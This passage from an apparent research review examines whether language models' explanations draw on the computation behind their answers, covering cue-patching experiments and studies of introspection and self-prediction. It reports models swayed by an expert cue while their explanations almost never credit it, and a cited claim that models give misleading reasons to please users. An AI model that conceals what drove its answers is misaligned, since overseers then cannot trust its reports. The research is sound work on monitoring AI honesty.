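| Model | Rise in answers naming the cued option (percentage points) | Explanations attributing the answer to the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
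| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 | 1.37 |

A word-matching program found the mentions. Eftekharizadeh checked its results by hand and found that it had missed only eight in 8,464 explanations, seven of them because the explanation reached its 48-token limit just before naming the expert.

An explanation can still use the cue without mentioning it. To test for this, Eftekharizadeh compared two versions of each prompt. In both, the transcript showed the model answering X, followed by "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The cue named X in one version and another wrong option, X′, in the other. Since nothing else differed, any difference in the explanation had to come from the cue.

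Eftekharizadeh mainly measured how much each intervention changed the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as switching the cue itself from X to X′. This measure can detect shifts far too small to alter the generated text.

Changing the cue did shift these probabilities slightly, so the explanation depends on the cue in some way. That alone doesn't show that the explanation uses the hidden states that produced the answer. The model could read the cue again while explaining, or react to the expert, who now disagrees with the answer.

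Eftekharizadeh therefore ran three tests inside the models, each with a control designed to produce the same kind of result without using the cue's identity. Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules for the main test before examining the final data.

### Important components against matched random ones

The first test looks for the parts of the model that carry the cue's effect. It disables or patches components one at a time, ranks them by how much the output changes, and checks whether a few account for most of the effect. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, so they will rank highly whether or not they carry the cue. The control is a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers.

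The test worked on the answer in an earlier experiment, which used a different cue and 35 questions. The top 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as matched random components did.

On the explanation, the top 24 at first recovered 2.42 times as much as the random set, which looks nearly as good. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was also only 0.57 times its spread across questions, again below a minimum of 2.

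Such ratios are fragile. In a check on the answer, Eftekharizadeh scored the same components on the whole output instead of a single position. Their advantage fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The method can therefore miss even a pathway that is known to exist, so its failure to find one for the explanation, where the cue's total effect is small, is weak evidence that none exists.

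### Moving states from the answering run into the explaining run

The second test addresses shared computation more directly. It saves the states of components that helped produce the answer, copies them into the run that produces the explanation, and measures how far the explanation moves towards the other cue. On 40 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, copying states from a run with the true cue moved the explanation by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue.

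States from a run with the other cue produced 0.189. If the copied states had carried the cue's identity into the explanation, the two cues should have had different effects. Eftekharizadeh separates the part that both have in common from the part that depends on the cue:

general part = (effect with X′ + effect with X) / 2

cue-specific part = (effect with X′ − effect with X) / 2

Here the general part is about 0.19 and the cue-specific part is about −0.003, so nearly all the movement came from inserting foreign states, regardless of which cue they carried.

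Even the general part was an error. The prompts had different lengths, so the procedure copied states from the cue's words onto words in the question. In a corrected version, the comparison prompt had a sentence of the same length in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The difference between the two cases was then −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022. These data don't rule out an effect of the cue's identity of about 2% of the full cue change.

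Eftekharizadeh writes that the general part remained clearly different from zero after the correction, but its reported interval, −0.050 to 0.035, includes zero. A further control, in which the expert recommended an option that didn't exist, shows a general effect more clearly. The general part was −0.053, about ten times as large as in the corrected version, while the cue-specific part was only 0.001. Someone who measured only how far the explanation moved could easily have mistaken this for a transfer of the cue.

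This test used one model and 40 questions and did not go past the development stage, so it is best read as a demonstration of what can go wrong.

### A cue direction against one fitted to scrambled labels

The third test is the main one, and Eftekharizadeh ran it on separate test questions with all four models. It looks for directions in the hidden states that represent which option the cue named. For question i and cue c, it treats the hidden state as the sum of a part due to the question, a part due to the cued option, and an error:

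h(i, c) = α(i) + β(c) + error

Subtracting the state with cue X from the state with cue X′ removes α(i), because the question is the same. The remaining difference estimates β(X′) − β(X). Fitting these differences over many questions gives an estimate of β for each option, and the direction for a pair of options is

v = (β(X′) − β(X)) / ‖β(X′) − β(X)‖

The states come from the last token of the answering prompt, just before the model answers. The model can attend to this position when it writes the explanation. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the fitted values best reproduced the differences on questions left out of the fit. This was layer 2 or 3. On the test questions, R² was between 0.94 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect reconstruction). The states therefore clearly contained the cue's identity, as expected for something stated in the prompt.

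How well the cue could be decoded had little to do with how strongly it affected the answer. It could be decoded almost equally well from Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B (R² of 0.941 and 0.955), although the cue affected the smaller model's answers less than half as strongly.

To test whether the explanation uses this information, Eftekharizadeh changed the state in two ways:

- *Erasure* removes the part of the state that lies along v: h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v.
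- *Replacement* sets that part to its value in the run with the other cue: h ← h + (⟨h′, v⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩)v, where h′ is the state from that run.

Each edit had two controls, a random direction with the statistical shape of typical hidden states and a direction fitted by the same procedure after randomly swapping the option letters in each training question. The cue direction met the criterion only if its effect was distinguishable from zero, the control reproduced less than half of that effect even at the upper end of the 95% interval, and the control's own effect was small on the overall scale.

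The effects below are percentages of the effect of actually changing the cue, with 95% intervals:

| Model | R² | Erasure (%) | Replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | −0.001 (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047 (0.020 to 0.075) |

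Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect. Qwen3-8B showed an effect that was distinguishable from zero but was about 0.01% of the cue change.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction had the largest effect in the study, and it clearly exceeded the effect of the random direction in all three repetitions. The result still failed the criterion, because a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size. Without this second control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

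The control leaves 24% to 39% of the effect unexplained, and in two of the three repetitions this remainder was distinguishable from zero. The 61% to 76% that the control does explain may overstate how much of the effect has nothing to do with the cue. The scrambled fit uses the same measured differences between states, so its directions are mixtures of genuine cue differences, and erasing one could remove some real information about the cue.

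A similar control would also make NeuroFaith's erasure test easier to interpret, because erasing a direction can lower a label's probability even if the model was not using the concept the direction is named after.

### The fourth model and the size of the edits

Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion on replacement against both controls in all three repetitions. Erasure had no clear effect. On an earlier set of 60 questions, its effect was 0.18% and distinguishable from zero, but on the test questions the estimate was slightly negative.

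The successful result has a flaw because the edits differed in size. Although all the directions have length 1, replacement moved the state nearly three times as far along the cue direction as along the scrambled one, and about twelve times as far as along the random one. A larger edit may have a larger effect regardless of what it represents.

The scrambled direction produced 16% to 23% of the cue direction's effect with a little over a third of the movement. If effects grow in proportion to movement, edits of equal size would have given roughly 40% to 65%, a range that includes the 50% limit. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the imbalance but did not rescale the results.

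Some of the negative results are also weaker evidence because the edits differed in size. On Qwen3-8B, the edits in the erasure controls were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the edit that erased the cue direction, which may have made the controls' effects look larger. The comparison on Llama-3.2-3B between erasing the cue direction and erasing the scrambled direction does not have this problem.

### What the cue study leaves open

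Eftekharizadeh did not establish whether the explanations used the cue. If an edit fails a control, that means only that the edit, at that place and strength, gave no convincing evidence that the explanations used the cue.

The edits could have missed the information behind the explanation. Each edit in the main test changed one direction at one token in one early layer, and the cue sentence stayed in the prompt. When generating the explanation, the model could have attended directly to that sentence or to states at other tokens, or used information that was spread over several positions or represented non-linearly. Choosing the layer where the cue was easiest to decode also favoured early layers, close to the original text, while the model may use the information in later layers.

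The comparison between cues is also confounded, because the expert agrees with the answer being explained when the cue names X but disagrees when it names X′. An effect could therefore come from the disagreement rather than from the option named, which limits even the one positive result.

Fixing the answer also has a drawback. When a model had not followed the cue, it was still prompted to justify choosing X, an answer it had not given. Llama-3.2-1B did not follow the cue on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions. The analysis included these cases, although the model had made no earlier decision in favour of X that its explanation could draw on.

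Finally, the models had between one and eight billion parameters, and the cue was an artificial sentence. Larger models may reuse more of the computation behind an answer. Biases learned in training may also be represented quite differently from a sentence in the prompt.

### Patching a model trained to describe its own behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) found a much closer link in a version of Qwen3-8B they had fine-tuned to describe its own behaviour. The questions contained a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the model learned to predict whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. The training targets for these predictions came from the original model's behaviour. A regularization term in the training loss kept the model's answers close to those of the original.

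The researchers then took pairs of questions with the same hint but different answers, where removing the hint would change only one of the answers. They copied hidden states from one question to the other, first while the model was answering and then while it was predicting the effect of removing the hint. For each output, they measured how much of the gap between the two questions the patch closed:

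closed gap = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

Here ℓ is a logit, the source is the question that supplied the state, and the target is the question that received it. The result is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the source's output. Across all tokens and layers, patches that moved the answer also tended to move the prediction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without regularization.

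Guo and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same activations for both outputs. Like Causal Faithfulness, though, the correlation compares locations, and both outputs depend on the same question and hint. The model with a correlation of 0.527 made predictions that fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own, which suggests that a moderate correlation can arise without a close link. The rise to 0.89 is therefore more informative than the high correlation alone, because it suggests that training can bring the two computations closer together.

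The result doesn't contradict the cue study, because the tasks are very different. Guo and colleagues trained their model to make these predictions, which follow a fixed template and contain no reasons. The model also had to work out its likely answers from the question, rather than justify an answer it had been given. Without this training, and with only a few examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B described its own behaviour correctly 14% to 18% of the time across three tasks.

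## Comparing a model's account of itself with another model's account

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to describe its own behaviour accurately, but a model may be able to do this without drawing on its internals. An observer who had studied the model's answers to thousands of questions might describe it just as well. Researchers therefore compare a model's account of itself with the account of a second model that has had the same chance to learn about the first. If the first model's account is still more accurate, it may be drawing on its own internals.

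This is called privileged access, a term from philosophy. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applies the idea to language models. Its *privileged access hypothesis* is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists it among the field's core hypotheses.

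The hypothesis is about models trained for this purpose. Explanations that follow a label usually come from models without such training, so evidence for the hypothesis may not apply to those explanations. All the models tested here are large language models, and most of the positive results come from fine-tuned ones.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made the comparison for behaviour. They asked models about responses they would give to a prompt, without letting them write the response or reason in writing first. The experiment had four steps:

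1. Record how one model, M1, responds to many prompts, and note a property of each response, such as its second character or whether it is an even number.
2. Fine-tune M1 to predict these properties from the prompts.
3. Fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour.
4. Test both on six datasets that this training did not include.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap either.

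Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

They suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer on questions about long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

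Self-simulation uses information that an outsider lacks, but it reveals only what the model would answer. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism because the main value of introspection would be learning why a model does something. Binder and colleagues came closer to that question when they trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Self-prediction had no advantage on this task. Llama 70B was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

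### Similarity or access

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and that alone could give it an advantage in describing itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* to the work of Binder and colleagues, who compared models that differ in many ways. To separate the effect of similarity from that of access to a model's own internals, Song and colleagues included very similar models, such as OLMo models that differ only in their random starting weights.

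They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. The first experiment used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured the model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which sentence was better and measured its preference between the two possible replies. Then, for every pair of models, they correlated model A's stated preferences with model B's direct preferences. If A has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's.

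More similar models agreed more, but comparing a model with itself added no further agreement. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

The objection does not refute Binder and colleagues, because the models in the grammar study were not trained to predict themselves, and GPT-4o also predicted itself poorly before training (32.6%). But the objection does show that their experiment lacks an M2 that closely resembles M1. If a model nearly identical to Llama could learn to predict Llama as well as Llama does, similar models would share the advantage.

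### Explaining features, patches and hints

The experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, published in November 2025, include such relatives and ask about internals as well as behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question, and obtained the correct answers as follows:

- *Features.* What kind of text activates a given direction in the hidden states? The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. A direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models had written them from examples of active text.
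- *Patching.* Suppose a hidden state from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the corresponding state in a run on "Paris is the capital of". Does the output change, and if so, to what? The researchers carried out each patch and recorded the outcome.
- *Removing input.* Would removing a hint, as in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, change the answer, and to what? The researchers ran the model with and without the hint.

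For features and patching, the explaining model received the relevant vector, inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. The table shows how well different models explained Llama 3.1 8B. For features, a language model judged how closely each description matched Neuronpedia's. For whole hidden states, the score measures how well the description predicts where a state's direction is active. Both scores are out of 100.

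| Explainer | Features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

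Llama 3.1 8B explained its own features better than Qwen3-8B or a Llama model almost nine times its size did, but two close relatives explained them as well as it did. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, the chat version explained the base model's features better than the base model did (57.1 against 43.5). This result contradicts the hypothesis, taken literally. The researchers attribute it to abilities the chat version gained from instruction training, and describe their finding as an advantage for a model and its variants.

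Self-explanation also needed less data. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on four measures, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own final performance. Even this smaller training set contained around 32,000 labelled features. When the researchers checked 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed the score to poor Neuronpedia labels more often than to the explaining model.

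### The argument from architecture

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like these follow from how the models are built. A model computes in its own space of hidden states, so it can use a vector from that space immediately, while another model must first learn to translate it. The model's advantage therefore doesn't require a special process for introspection.

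The feature results support this argument. Llama 3.1 70B needed an extra layer to convert the smaller model's vectors into its format. When the researchers trained that layer in advance to match the two models' hidden states, the larger model's score for features rose from 63.9 to 74.1, close to the smaller model's score. In general, other models explained the target better when their hidden states were more similar to the target's.

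The argument fits the other two tasks less well. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model predicted the outcome exactly, including the new output if there was one. "Other model" means Llama 3.1 8B when the target is Qwen3-8B, and vice versa.

| Task | Target | Itself | Other model | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
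| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

For patching, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B without giving it the inserted vector. It still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes exactly, more than Llama did with the vector, so trouble translating vectors can't explain that part of the advantage. But this also means Qwen3-8B could answer most of these questions without the hidden state they were about. Sometimes the position of the patch was enough to predict the outcome. In the data for Llama, a patch at the point where the prompt listed the alternative answer always changed the output.

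The hint task has no inserted vector, so translation plays no role in it. Self-simulation is the more likely explanation, because a model that can work out what it would answer without the hint has the information it needs. Llama's results fit this well. It was only about 3 points better than Qwen3-8B at predicting *whether* its answer would change (74.2 against 71.3 on F1), but 7.5 points better at predicting *what* the answer would be. This may also be why Binder and colleagues, who asked only whether a hint would sway the model, found no advantage. Qwen3-8B had a large advantage on both parts, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

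The November study also keeps the target model fixed while the explaining copy changes during training, so the copy learns to explain an earlier version of itself. Guo and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, tested whether the explanations follow the changed model, using cases where the trained model's behaviour and the original's called for different explanations. The trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals, even though all its training labels described the original model. Memorized labels can't easily explain this result, but a model that simulates its own answers would produce it too.

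### Reporting preferences that training instilled

Plunkett and colleagues asked about the factors behind a decision, which is closer to what an explanation is supposed to give. They invented 100 agents, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each agent received five random weights between −100 and 100, and preferred the option with the higher total:

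score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled to be comparable, and ω₁ to ω₅ are the weights. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices without stating the weights. They used 5,000 new choices by the models to estimate the weights the models had learned, and then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute.

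The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos did not help in predicting the weights. Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

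The first of these results matters most for ordinary explanations, because the models reported their weights moderately well before any training to do so. But Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for introspection. Learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes. Singh and colleagues add that the models could be retrieving a stored fact about themselves instead of monitoring a decision as they make it.

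This experiment had no informed outsider either. The original models had seen none of the choices, but anyone who sampled enough of them could estimate the weights, as the researchers did with a simple regression. The reports also describe stable preferences. A model's report of these could be accurate while its explanation of a particular choice was wrong, for instance if an odd phrase in the prompt had affected that choice.

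### Questions that an outsider could answer

Some apparent self-reports need no inside information. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. Models sometimes seemed to report it correctly, but they were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains, another model can infer the temperature from the text alone. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

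Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model sees texts labelled according to its own hidden states and must predict the labels of new texts. They ran two controls:

- They trained a probe on the embeddings of the input, before the model had processed it. The probe did as well as the model, so the labels were predictable without any later hidden states.
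- They shuffled the original labels of the texts before fitting the direction that defined the hidden-state labels. The new labels still depended on hidden states but no longer matched an obvious property of the text, and the model's accuracy fell to nearly the level of always guessing the most common label.

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic also tested whether models notice when researchers add a concept's direction to their hidden states. This information is internal by design, but a model might detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the hidden states alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported this as an internal intervention too. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an internal intervention and neither, it performed near chance.

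These controls do not apply directly to the November study, whose outside models also had access to the input, or to Plunkett and colleagues' random weights. Singh and colleagues' broader requirement, that introspection involve *second-order computation*, does apply to both. In second-order computation, a model represents facts about its own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing", so self-simulation would not qualify.

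A faithful explanation does not have to meet that requirement. On the shared computation account, the explanation only has to draw on the states that produced the label and put their content into words. The model need not represent those states as its own, and it may be able to use them only because they are in its own format. The argument from architecture therefore counts against calling the process introspection, but not against shared computation.

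### From trained reports to ordinary explanations

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues deny that models have access to the processes behind their outputs. They also argue that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explaining, and that models may give misleading reasons because they tend to please the user. The denial of access is too strong as a claim about what is possible. Trained models predict some facts about themselves better than differently built models trained on the same facts. Even the untrained Llama 3.1 8B described its own whole hidden states better than the trained Qwen3-8B described them (43.3 against 21.1), though only after researchers had inserted the states and kept the best of five attempts.

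The position has more support as a description of ordinary explanations. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact effect of removing a hint only 8.9% of the time, mostly because it predicted a change in just 8.6% of cases, when about two-thirds of its answers changed. This failure doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or had not learned to report it. Either way, a user who asked that model whether the hint had mattered would usually have got the wrong answer.

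The trained reports also answer a different kind of question from ordinary explanations. The hint question names the possible cause and has one correct answer, so researchers can train on it, whereas someone who asks "why?" wants the model to find the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects behaviours whose causes are harder to guess. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the code named its parameters "max" and "min". When they were named "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

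When models were trained to predict whether a given edit would change such behaviour, the training generalized to new kinds of prompts. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

Access to the hidden states may not be enough to find such causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave another language model three tools for reading the target's hidden states, and none of them improved its predictions of what an edit would do. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. A model that draws on its own states when it explains a label might face the same problem.

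Answering the hint question also differs in timing from explaining an answer already given. A model can answer the hint question by computing an answer afresh, so it could be excellent at self-simulation and still reconstruct its reasons when it explains an earlier answer.

A stricter version of the borrowed-explanation test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could address ordinary explanations directly. Researchers could take two models that differ only in their random starting weights, train the second on many of the first one's labels, and have both explain the same labels. If the first model's explanations were still more useful for predicting its answers to edited inputs, it would be unlikely that the second model's explanations did worse because that model was too different from the first or too unfamiliar with its labels.
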